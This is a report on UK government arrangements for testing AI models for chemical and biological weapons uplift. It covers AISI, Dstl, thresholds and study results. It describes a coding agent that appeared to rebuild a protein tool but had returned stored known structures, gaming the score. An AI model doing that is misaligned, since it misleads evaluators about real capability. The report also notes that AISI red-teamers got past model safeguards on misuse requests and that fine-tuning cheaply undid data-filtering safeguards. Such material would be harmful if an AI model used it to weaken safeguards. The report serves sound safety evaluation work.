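# How the UK AI Security Institute Works with Dstl and Other Government Laboratories on Chemical and Biological Risk

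## The government bodies involved and who is responsible for what

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers to national security and public safety, including the danger that a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Testing for this requires experts on AI models and experts on the weapons, who work in different parts of government. AISI employs the model testers. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), has chemical and biological defence scientists at Porton Down in Wiltshire. Ministers said in February 2025 that AISI would work with Dstl. Two civilian agencies study dangerous diseases, and four departments share the decision about how much risk is acceptable.

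Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AISI calls its chemistry and biology research "dual-use science", meaning knowledge or skill that serves beneficial work but could also be used for weapons. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or can help a person do. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources. For example, if one group of beginners attempts a harmless laboratory exercise with only the internet, and a similar group also has a model, the uplift is the difference between their results. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access.

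A model may do very well on an evaluation but give little uplift, because the same help is available through a web search. A model that gives a great deal of uplift in testing may still be hard to misuse if its safeguards hold. Testing a model also can't show whether anyone who wants a weapon has the money, materials and patience to build one. Judging that threat requires intelligence about people as well as knowledge of models.

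### AISI and its Chem-Bio team

The government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to its website, it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It studies what models can do, develops ways to reduce the risks, and passes its findings to policymakers and allied governments.

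AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its existence. On 22 July 2026, the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. AISI's website still places it in DSIT.

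AISI's Chem-Bio team handles the work on weapons. A job advert for a co-lead, *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio- Level 6 Low*, describes a team of around 20 people: machine-learning engineers, biologists and chemists who also work with machine learning, and government experts. They study large language models, open-source tools and narrower AI tools made for biology. The new recruit would focus on specialised models, building evaluations, benchmarks and technical safeguards for them. They would also commission outside research and build relationships across government, "including the national security community". The advert does not name Dstl. It is undated, but it uses the institute's current name and so comes from after February 2025. The team's size may have changed since.

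### Dstl and Porton Down

Dstl is older and far larger. The government created it in July 2001 by breaking up an earlier defence research agency. It is now an executive agency of the MOD, so it has its own management but remains part of the department. In its annual report for 2024–25, Dstl (2025) said it had a workforce of more than 5,000 and supplied specialist services to the MOD, the Home Office and the rest of government. The MOD is its main customer. In April 2025 Dstl joined the National Armaments Director Group, which also includes the MOD's equipment buyers.

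AISI can ask Dstl for help as one part of government to another, but Dstl has other demands on its time. Dstl lists how it prioritises its scientists' time among its corporate risks. The chair of its board praised a "single front door" for requests, which had saved money by catching duplicates and requests that did not fit defence priorities. AISI would presumably have to justify its requests against those priorities.

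Porton Down has housed British defence science for more than a century and is home to Dstl's main chemical and biological research, according to the UK Defence Journal's *New Porton Down lab to counter biological threats*. Britain once ran an offensive weapons programme there but abandoned it long ago (Kaszeta, 2026, *Project Andromeda*), and the work is now defensive. Dstl's scientists analyse dangerous pathogens and agents, advise during incidents and test protective equipment, in one case on a sensor-covered robotic mannequin in a toxic atmosphere. Labmate Online describes Dstl as host to the UK's only "sovereign" capability of this kind, meaning one that the country controls itself. In the best-known case, in 2018, Porton Down analysed samples of the Novichok nerve agent that Russia had used on British soil.

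Dstl also leads the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium. *DASA challenge*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for an MOD-funded research competition, defines microbial forensics as the attempt to determine whether an incident involving a biological hazard is natural or deliberate, and where the material came from. Specialists from human, animal, plant and aquatic health, food safety and universities attended a workshop that Dstl hosted for the consortium. The consortium's Technical Authority is Simon Weller, a Dstl microbiologist who wrote about its work in *Invisible Challenges, Visible Action* (2025). By July 2026 every laboratory in the network had the first shared analysis tool, and members had run a computer-based exercise with Canada's public health agency in detecting genetic engineering. The consortium expects to declare a first working capability in 2027.

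Its members use AI to spot engineered organisms in sequence data. But expertise in forensics doesn't guarantee expertise in AISI's work, because forensics begins once something has been found or released, while AISI tries to measure a danger before anyone has acted on it.

Porton Down is also due a new biological laboratory, named after Ernest Bevin, for research into protecting the UK and its NATO allies against biological threats. UKTN's *UK government to invest £580m in new defence technology* (2026) describes the £580 million as four years of infrastructure funding for Dstl that includes the laboratory, so the building itself may well cost less, although ministers have presented the full sum as its cost. Kaszeta quotes a defence minister's answer to Parliament that the project should enter concept design in the financial year 2027–28, with construction after that. Any work Dstl does for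 AISI in the next few years will therefore take place in the existing buildings.

### The two health agencies

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) protects the public from infectious disease and other health threats. Its laboratories at Porton Down are separate from Dstl's, so a news story about "Porton Down" may concern either organisation. UKHSA says microbiological research there dates back to 1940 and that its staff have worked on diseases including Ebola, Lassa fever and anthrax. The UK Government's *Huge biosecurity centre investment to boost pandemic protection* sets out UKHSA's plan to move its research from Porton Down and Colindale, in north London, to a new centre in Harlow.

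The Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) does comparable work for farming and wildlife. Its science director said in a UK Government press release that its scientists at Weybridge in Surrey are central to the country's surveillance of animal disease and its response to outbreaks. The government is spending £1 billion on the site. APHA matters here because many dangerous pathogens pass between animals and people, and because an attack could target livestock or crops.

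UKHSA, APHA and Dstl have worked together for years, and the UK Government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* formalises their collaboration. AISI is not one of the three. In October 2026 ministers also grouped the three agencies with a new non-profit, the AI Biosecurity Lab, in a National AI Biosecurity Initiative.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

In January 2026 an MP asked the government whether it had a defined threshold of dangerous capability in frontier AI, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that would trigger action. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the Home Office, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the Cabinet Office and the MOD together manage these risks, including defining thresholds for harm. DSIT sets no thresholds in areas that other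 departments are responsible for. AISI researches the risks, advises on technical remedies and supplies evidence that other departments can act on.

Narayan said who owns the threshold, but not whether one exists, which was the question, or which of the four departments leads. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). A classified threshold could still exist. If one does, AI companies and the public cannot know what it is.

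AISI's move to the Cabinet Office has since made this division less clear. In January, its parent department had no part in setting thresholds for weapons, but the Cabinet Office is one of the four departments that set them. The July announcement contains nothing about whether AISI itself gains a role.

The same MP also asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI judged a serious risk of helping users develop such weapons. In a second answer, headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government believes in regulating AI at the point of use, through the laws of each sector. He cited as examples the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and legislation that protects against high-risk chemical and biological incidents. He added that AISI works in partnership with AI companies. None of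 this is a power to stop a release, and a company barred from government contracts could still offer its model to everyone else.

AISI cannot require companies to give it access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it depends on the companies' goodwill, and the Commons committee likewise found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, if Parliament passes it, would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

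### How the Biological Security Strategy divides the work

For biological risks there is a second map of responsibilities. The government published its Biological Security Strategy in 2023 and tracks it through 15 outcomes, each with an owner. In the progress report of 14 July 2026, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), these are the ones that bear most closely on AI and weapons:

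| Outcome | Owner in July 2026 | AI-related work listed under it |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Responsible innovation | DSIT | AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*; options for legislation on AI-enabled biological capabilities |
| 6. Preventing the development and use of biological weapons | Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre (CPACC), a unit that several departments share | Papers on AI risks for the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinates export controls |
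| 11. Microbial forensics | MOD | AI tools for analysing biological samples |

AISI's published work comes under innovation policy, while CPACC is responsible for stopping people from acquiring biological weapons. This division makes some sense, because AISI's results have many uses besides counter-proliferation. But it means that the people who measure whether a model could help a weapon-maker are accountable for different outcomes from the people whose job is to stop weapon-makers.

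Eight days after the progress report, the government announced the break-up of DSIT. Responsibility for Outcome 5 may have moved with AISI to the Cabinet Office or with science policy to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade; the Cabinet Office did not specify which in its July fact sheet. The department that took on Outcome 5 also took on the plan to scope legislation on AI and biology. The strategy is about biological security and has no outcome for chemical weapons, so Narayan's list of four departments is the guide to who is responsible for those.

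### An example: AISI finds a worrying capability

Suppose AISI tests a new model shortly before release and finds that it gives beginners far more help towards a biological weapon than the internet does.

AISI tests the model if the company has given it access. It would then make sense for weapons specialists, most obviously those at Dstl, to check the result, because a model's advice can look convincing and be wrong. The strategy report and the January answers contain no rule on when AISI must consult Dstl or whose view prevails if their scientists disagree.

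According to Narayan, the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the MOD would then have to judge the threat. CPACC also has an interest because it is responsible for weapons prevention. These bodies would want intelligence on who might use such a model. The Commons committee cites an October 2026 speech in which the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, described rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons. Senior officials from across government meet every quarter to discuss biological security, and a group of chief scientific advisers meets equally often to discuss chemical, biological and radiological risks. Either group could consider AISI's finding, but a company may release a model within weeks, and the government has not said that AISI's results go to these meetings.

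The company is best placed to act on the finding. It can strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, and AISI can advise it on how. The police and the Home Office can use existing law against a person who tries to make a weapon. Ministers can ask the company to wait. Narayan made roughly that request to developers in general in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), telling them that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Judging by his January answer, no minister could order the company to wait.

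AISI can also warn the Prime Minister directly. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, did so in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI put on its website on 30 November. That day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control, and he called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper also reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". This warning was about AI in general, and a specific finding about one model and one weapon would be far harder to publish. An international agreement in 2027 would also come too late for a model due out next month.

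## What official documents say about the partnership

The earliest official mention of AISI working with Dstl seems to date from February 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, renamed the institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, had one sentence about Dstl. Ten days later Kyle gave Parliament the same news in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). That day he also described the work with Dstl in more detail in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Kyle, 2025).

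| Document | Wording on Dstl | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | AISI "will also partner across government", including with Dstl | "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI" |
| Written statement, 24 February | AISI "will partner across government", including with Dstl | To deal with serious AI risks that have security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse |
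| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | AISI's scientists and experts "collaborate closely" with Dstl | "to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI" |

The letter is the most specific of these. In the written statement, Kyle listed Dstl with the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and "the national security community", and gave one broad purpose for all of them. In the letter, he gave Dstl its own sentence and mentioned LASR and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the next. The letter refers to "dual-use science", AISI's label for chemistry and biology, so it comes closest to an official statement that Dstl helps AISI assess chemical and biological risk. Kyle did not say what Dstl's staff do, which could range from writing test questions to advising on what a real weapon-maker would find difficult.

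### "Will partner" or "collaborate closely"

The change of tense matters because it could indicate when the work started. Dstl scientists may have contributed to AISI's early chemical and biological tests if Dstl was already helping AISI in 2024, but not if the work began with the announcement.

Several details suggest the partnership was already under way. Just before the sentence on Dstl, Kyle wrote that AISI "will continue to work closely with partners across government". In the press release, he said the institute's work "won't change", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke of a "deepening partnership with the national security community". But Hogarth did not name Dstl, and the written statement lists Dstl separately from that community.

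Kyle's treatment of another announcement is a reason for caution. The press release also announced a new AISI team on criminal misuse of AI. Kyle wrote in the written statement that the institute "will also launch" this team, but in his letter of the same day he wrote that he had already launched it. He probably reused the press release's future tense in the statement and updated it in the letter. The team was at most a few days old, and the work with Dstl could be just as new. An existing relationship seems more likely, since "collaborate closely" would be an odd way to describe ten days' work, but Kyle gave no starting date.

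### Before 2025

AISI's earlier publications leave its relationship with Dstl unclear. In a September 2023 progress report, AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), named its first partners, which were outside organisations such as the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. The security establishment was represented on the taskforce's advisory board, whose members included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. The report does not mention Dstl. By the end of October, the taskforce had 11 partner organisations across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour, according to the summary of *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023).

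In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT justified a state testing body by arguing that only governments could run evaluations that touched on national security, because these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". Tests of dual-use capabilities, including chemical and biological science, would "draw heavily from relevant expertise inside and outside of government". The passage does not name any sources of this expertise, though Dstl is an obvious candidate within government.

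The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) covers an April 2024 exercise on publicly available models, with chemistry and biology among its four subjects, and mentions that AISI had already tested one frontier model before its release. AISI wrote at some length about its partnerships with the American and Canadian institutes but did not mention Dstl, so the report leaves unclear whether Dstl was helping with the tests. AISI was therefore testing models on chemistry and biology at least ten months before a minister publicly connected it with Porton Down's scientists.

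### AISI's own account

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, names Dstl as an existing partner. In it, AISI wrote that it had "built partnerships" with AI companies, universities and parts of government, and listed Dstl alongside LASR, the NCSC and the national security community. The partnerships were meant to give AISI insight into current threats, so that it could judge whether a model's abilities might lead to real harm.

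AISI described the partners, a little strangely, as "segments of the UK government with expertise in AI and cyber risks". That fits the NCSC much better than Dstl, a laboratory known for chemical and biological defence. The wording may just be loose, or it may mean that Dstl helps AISI with more than chemistry and biology, since its scientists work on many other subjects. AISI credits the NCSC and LASR in its section on cyber misuse and the Home Office in the one on crime, but doesn't name Dstl in either. It left out the section on dual-use science, where it would most naturally have described Dstl's part.

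Later references to the partnership are vaguer. In December 2025 the UK government published a factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), to accompany AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public overview of two years of model testing. The factsheet describes AISI as having close help from government experts, including those of the NCSC and "defence science agencies", in tracking new developments, countering cyber threats and making the country more resilient. Dstl is presumably one of these agencies, but the factsheet does not name it or connect it with chemical and biological testing. Someone who read only the factsheet would think the defence scientists worked mostly on cyber security.

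An AI Security Institute job advert for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, with a closing date of 6 September 2026, also mentions Dstl. AISI considered experience "in or with" Dstl, the MOD or UKHSA an advantage, along with experience in universities, AI companies and biotech firms. It told applicants that over the next year the Chem-Bio team would work more deeply than ever before with AI labs, the wider biotech and pharmaceutical industry and the "security services". The advert is weak evidence of a partnership, because an employer may want people from organisations it has no formal link with. But it suggests that AISI still valued Dstl's expertise eighteen months after Kyle's letter.

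The annual reports of DSIT and Dstl add little. In DSIT (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, the permanent secretary credited AISI with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models and securing access agreements with the major developers, but did not mention Dstl. In Dstl's report for the previous year, the chief executive wrote about the Strategic Defence Review and Dstl's restructuring, but not about AISI. These omissions are weak evidence about the partnership, because Dstl's work passed £1 billion a year for the first time in 2023–24, and a small project with AISI would be unlikely to appear in its chief executive's opening statement.

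### The "standing capability" in the biosecurity reports

The progress reports on the Biological Security Strategy are a better source, since AI-assisted weapons fall within the strategy's scope. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) lists what departments achieved in the strategy's first two years, including a "standing capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse". AISI is named only in the footnote.

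"Standing" means the capability is permanent and the government does not have to assemble a new team for each model. "Capability" is less precise, because in government it can cover people, equipment and methods spread over several organisations. Here it could include Dstl's scientists as well as AISI's, or AISI's alone. According to the same entry, the government had worked with companies to help them "develop their own thresholds" for risk, so officials were advising companies on thresholds at least six months before Narayan's answer about the government's own thresholds.

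The 2025 report lists Dstl separately, as leader of the forensics consortium, which then had ten laboratories. In the July 2026 report, the UK Government mentioned AISI for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and promised a second edition within a year, with more on what models can do in biology. It mentioned Dstl separately, for forensics and for the new laboratory at Porton Down. Neither report connects the two bodies, and the phrase "standing capability" no longer appears in 2026.

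The reports list AISI's publications and Dstl's forensic tools separately because they count towards different outcomes of the strategy. Scientists from both organisations could therefore work together every week without their joint work getting its own entry. According to a footnote in both reports, some work under the strategy cannot be made public for national security reasons. That probably includes any joint testing of what AI could contribute to a weapon.

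### The National AI Biosecurity Initiative

In October 2026 the government publicly gave Dstl a role in AI and biology that did not include AISI. On 24 October the Cabinet Office introduced the AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL) as part of a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which brings the lab together with Dstl, UKHSA, APHA and the life sciences industry. It was part of a larger set of measures the Chancellor, John Healey, announced that day in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

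AIBL is to operate independently, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in non-cash commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will take part in research and offer access to some of their models.

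According to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026), the whole initiative has £165 million. If AIBL's £100 million comes out of that sum, £65 million is left for everything else. The Cabinet Office did not give a figure for Dstl.

The initiative's purpose is defensive. AIBL will start by trying to detect emerging biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. It will do this partly by supporting the national biosecurity centres, which include Dstl's site at Porton Down. The Cabinet Office did not give AIBL the job of measuring whether a new AI model could help an attacker.

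The announcement mentions AISI only as a model for how to run such an organisation. Like AISI, the new lab is supposed to attract leading technical people and have enough autonomy to move quickly. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports Budget plans that list £120 million for AISI separately from the biosecurity money. AISI was involved in another announcement that autumn, a press release on AI risks that it had issued twelve days earlier with the Cabinet Office and the NCSC. No later announcement appears to give AISI a part in the initiative.

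One reason to keep AISI and AIBL apart is that AIBL will depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for much of its resources, while AISI has to test such companies' models impartially. But AISI knows which abilities in new models are most worrying, and people who design detection systems and vaccines would want to know that early. The government has not explained its reasons. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office puts it under the department that announced AIBL, so the two could exchange findings without AISI having a formal role in the initiative.

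### The objection that AISI is moving towards military AI

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, criticised the partnership with Dstl in a statement responding to AISI's change of name. She argued that it "heralds" a turn by the British government towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She considers this dangerous because the models have security weaknesses, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She also worried that AISI would scrutinise such systems superficially and so give them official approval before they were ready. She wrote that proper evaluation has to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

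At OpenAI, Khlaaf led the safety evaluation of Codex, an AI model for writing software. In 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that she would lead Trail of Bits' cyber security work with the Taskforce.

Khlaaf's reading does not fit the purpose Kyle gave. Assessing a model's dual-use scientific capabilities means finding out whether it could help someone do harm, which does not require the armed forces to adopt it. None of the official descriptions of the partnership includes preparing AI for military use among AISI's tasks. However, she was responding to the 14 February announcement, which had the broadest wording on Dstl of the three documents. Its phrase "the risks posed by frontier AI" could well include the risks of using it in defence.

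Her argument also rests on more than the wording. Dstl exists to give the armed forces and security services an advantage through science, so it has its own reasons to learn what frontier models can do. The government has not described any rule that would stop Dstl from using what it learns with AISI for other purposes. The October initiative confirms part of her prediction, since AIBL is supposed to bring frontier AI to the national biosecurity centres, including a defence laboratory. But that AI is for spotting outbreaks and developing vaccines, and it comes through AIBL. So far there is no public sign that AISI's work with Dstl has led to AI in weapons or military operations.

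Her point about independence is harder to answer. The press release that announced the work with Dstl also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services. A different unit of DSIT negotiated that agreement, but the government was still seeking a partnership with Anthropic while AISI was evaluating its models.

### Agreements, money and staff

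Searches turn up no published agreement between AISI and Dstl, no budget or staff count for their joint work, and no joint paper. AISI has been more open about its foreign partners. It publicised its memorandum of understanding with the American institute in 2024, and its arrangement with Canada included ways for each side to lend the other staff. Ministers have reasons to publicise a deal with an ally that don't apply to two parts of the same government. Those can work together through an internal letter or a request for a few scientists' time. Such documents rarely become public even when the subject is harmless, so their absence from the public record doesn't show that none exist.

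## What expertise is needed to test AI models for chemical and biological risk

Testing whether an AI model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon takes roughly six steps. Testers choose threat scenarios, write tests, measure how well people do on them, measure how much the model helps, check some results in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments), and judge what the results mean for real risk. AISI doesn't take every model through every step, and it has published little about who supplies the expertise.

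| Step | Knowledge needed | Who supplied it, according to published documents |
|---|---|---|
| Choose threat scenarios | How attackers and weapons programmes work, and what holds them back | Not disclosed |
| Write the tests | Practical virology, bacteriology and chemistry; test design | AISI, with any outside authors unnamed |
| Set a human baseline | Specialists willing to sit the same tests | People with PhDs or similar experience, employers not given |
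| Measure uplift | Behavioural science and statistics | AISI, with any partners unnamed |
| Check results in a wet lab | Bench skills and a suitable laboratory | Laboratory not named |
| Judge real risk | All of the above, plus intelligence about who might attack | Several departments have a role, but Dstl's part is not disclosed |

Based on what Dstl does, its scientists would plausibly matter most for choosing the scenarios and judging the real risk. Many university scientists could write a hard question about virology, but far fewer have studied how someone might turn a pathogen or toxic chemical into a weapon. In his letter of February 2025, Kyle mentions only the assessment of "dual-use scientific capabilities", which could cover any of the six steps.

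### Written tests and human baselines

Most of AISI's published results on chemistry and biology are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Keeping them private makes it less likely that the answers are in a model's training data.

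AISI gave the same questions to people with PhDs in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models outscored the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts later that year. By 2025 the best model's biology score was 60% higher than the experts', or about 61%.

The choice of experts affects the comparison with AI models. Someone who has worked in biosecurity policy may know little about laboratory technique, and even a good virologist may struggle with questions about bacteria. AISI didn't say in its chemistry and biology chapter how many people took the tests or how many came from policy jobs.

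Some of the questions are about troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has failed. Experts scored 44% on these in biology and 38% in chemistry, and the best models did almost 90% better than the experts. AISI also tested advice based on photographs, such as a picture of bacterial colonies in a dish, in three tasks. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on these, and in mid-2025 a model beat them on two of the three. Other AI models do much of the marking in these tests. AISI is still working on how to check their marking, which also takes subject knowledge because a wrong answer can be well written.

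AISI's tests on plasmid design show how far a model can get by itself. Plasmids are circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. AISI gave models web search and biology software and asked them to find the DNA sequences for a design. The best models found the sequences every time when they had the database keys. Models were also getting better at a harder version in which they had to work out which sequences they needed. But they still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. AISI called AI-assisted plasmid design "a major shift in capabilities" that might cut the work from weeks to days. That seems a little strong for models that could not yet reliably complete a design, although someone with training could presumably correct the order.

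### Measuring uplift

To measure uplift, AISI ran a study in which people with no scientific background wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus from genetic material. One group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, not to all attempts, so "nearly five times the odds" does not mean "nearly five times as likely". Suppose 10 in 100 people succeed with only the internet. Their odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. If AI multiplied those odds by five, they would be 5 to 9, or 5 successes in every 14 attempts, which is about 36%. If AI instead made people five times as likely to succeed, 50 in 100 would do so.

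Assuming the same hypothetical 10% success rate without AI, AISI's ratio of 4.7 implies a success rate of about 34% with AI, with a confidence interval of 24% to 47%. If only 1% succeeded without AI, about 4.5% would succeed with it. AISI published neither the internet group's success rate nor the number of participants alongside the ratio, so readers cannot tell how many more people succeeded with AI. The internet-only control group is still a strength of the study.

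### Checking results in a laboratory

AISI scores the protocols that models write on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. Because a protocol can look right on paper and still fail, AISI then had some of the models' protocols tested in a wet lab to check the scores. AISI hasn't said which laboratory tested them, how many it tested or how many worked.

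AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks with a language model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The Trends Report gives no participant numbers or success rates for these studies and describes no control group. The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret, because the most determined people may both ask more questions and do better anyway.

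When novices fail at an experiment despite a model's help, someone who knows the experiment has to read the model's advice to find out why. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested whether language models helped novices in a wet lab and found no clear uplift. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. The participants' lack of hands-on skill, the usual explanation, was therefore not the only obstacle. The analysis also found that a 2026 model gave correct advice where a mid-2025 model had been wrong, so a laboratory result can go out of date quickly.

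### The October 2026 studies of biological AI tools

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) is mostly about general-purpose models. According to its web version, it covers models released up to October 2025. The promised second edition does not appear to have been published yet. *Updates on AISI's work* lists only the first edition in posts up to 26 October 2026, and searches find no later one. AISI did, however, publish two studies of specialised biological tools on 26 October 2026.

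Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Their developers often release them openly, so anyone can download and alter them. Some developers leave data on viruses out of the training material as a safeguard, and have cited this as a reason open release is safe, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

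To test this safeguard, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with and without viral proteins and compared them at each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test scored how well the models' rankings of mutations by predicted effect matched laboratory measurements, with 1 as a perfect match. From the smallest size to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with them but by only 0.071 for models trained without them. On other proteins, scores for both rose by about 0.23.

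The filter therefore worked, but its effect didn't last. The researchers restored nearly all the lost performance by training the filtered models further on the missing data, which cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. This is sobering because filtering had looked like one of the better defences for open models. In 2025 the AI Security Institute reported, from work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, that filtering a language model's training data resisted this kind of tampering more than ten times better than safeguards added after training.

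Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single model design, which is relatively weak on viral proteins. Most of the damage from filtering was in one family of viruses. The researchers suggest that governments and developers may need to control access to the models themselves or to the most sensitive data. Seven of the twelve authors work at AISI, and the others are independent or work at Oxford, SecureBio or the Broad Institute in the US. The team used the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI supercomputer. Dstl is not among the affiliations or acknowledgements.

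The other study tests another way to get round controls on biological tools. Biosecurity specialists used to separate language models, which give novices knowledge, from biological tools, which let experts do more. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software by themselves, could blur that line by helping people to modify biological tools or build their own.

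*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four coding agents could rebuild three tools: one that designs protein sequences, one that generates protein structures, and an unnamed commercial-style tool, closed to the public, that designs molecules. The agents had training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. Each agent tried to rebuild each tool three times with only the abstract of the paper about it and three times with the full text, for 72 attempts in all. The researchers compared each result with the original tool on one main measure.

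The best attempt at the sequence tool reached 112.5% of the original's score, and all four agents roughly matched the molecule tool. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average. But the agents were optimising for a single score, so a score above 100% doesn't mean the new tool is better. In 24 attempts, mostly at the sequence tool, the researchers found signs that an agent may have remembered details of the published work.

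No agent clearly rebuilt the structure generator, the most complex of the three. One appeared to succeed, with average scores of about 100%, but it had returned known structures from a stored list. The researchers discovered this by comparing its output with a public database of proteins. Someone who looked only at the scores would have reported a dangerous new ability that didn't exist. As a control, the researchers ran the original tool's training code under the same limits. It produced nothing usable, so 12 hours may have been too short for anyone.

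AISI and SecureBio wrote this study together and don't credit Dstl. The Trends Report's chemistry and biology chapter doesn't credit Dstl or any other outside body, though AISI lists the report's contributors by name, without affiliations. Defence scientists could have advised on these studies without being credited, but nothing published shows that they worked on any of them.

### Judging what the results mean for real risk

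*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. Maiwald and colleagues say their own work has the same limit, because they measured what models can do with viral proteins but had no way to convert that into a probability of harm.

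Estimating risk from a test score requires estimating which obstacles the model removes and which remain. A model might write an excellent protocol for someone who can't obtain the materials, or give a group modest help that is the only thing it lacks. Dstl's scientists are plausibly well placed to help with that estimate. AISI also compares models with the risk thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, while other departments are responsible for the government's own thresholds.

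Testing safeguards also requires specialists in attacking AI systems. In tests of two models released six months apart, the AI Security Institute got both to answer requests about biological misuse. This took an expert ten minutes with the older model and more than seven hours with the newer one. A biologist still has to read the answers, because getting an answer doesn't show that it is correct or that a novice could use it.

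### How far AISI's own staff can replace outside help

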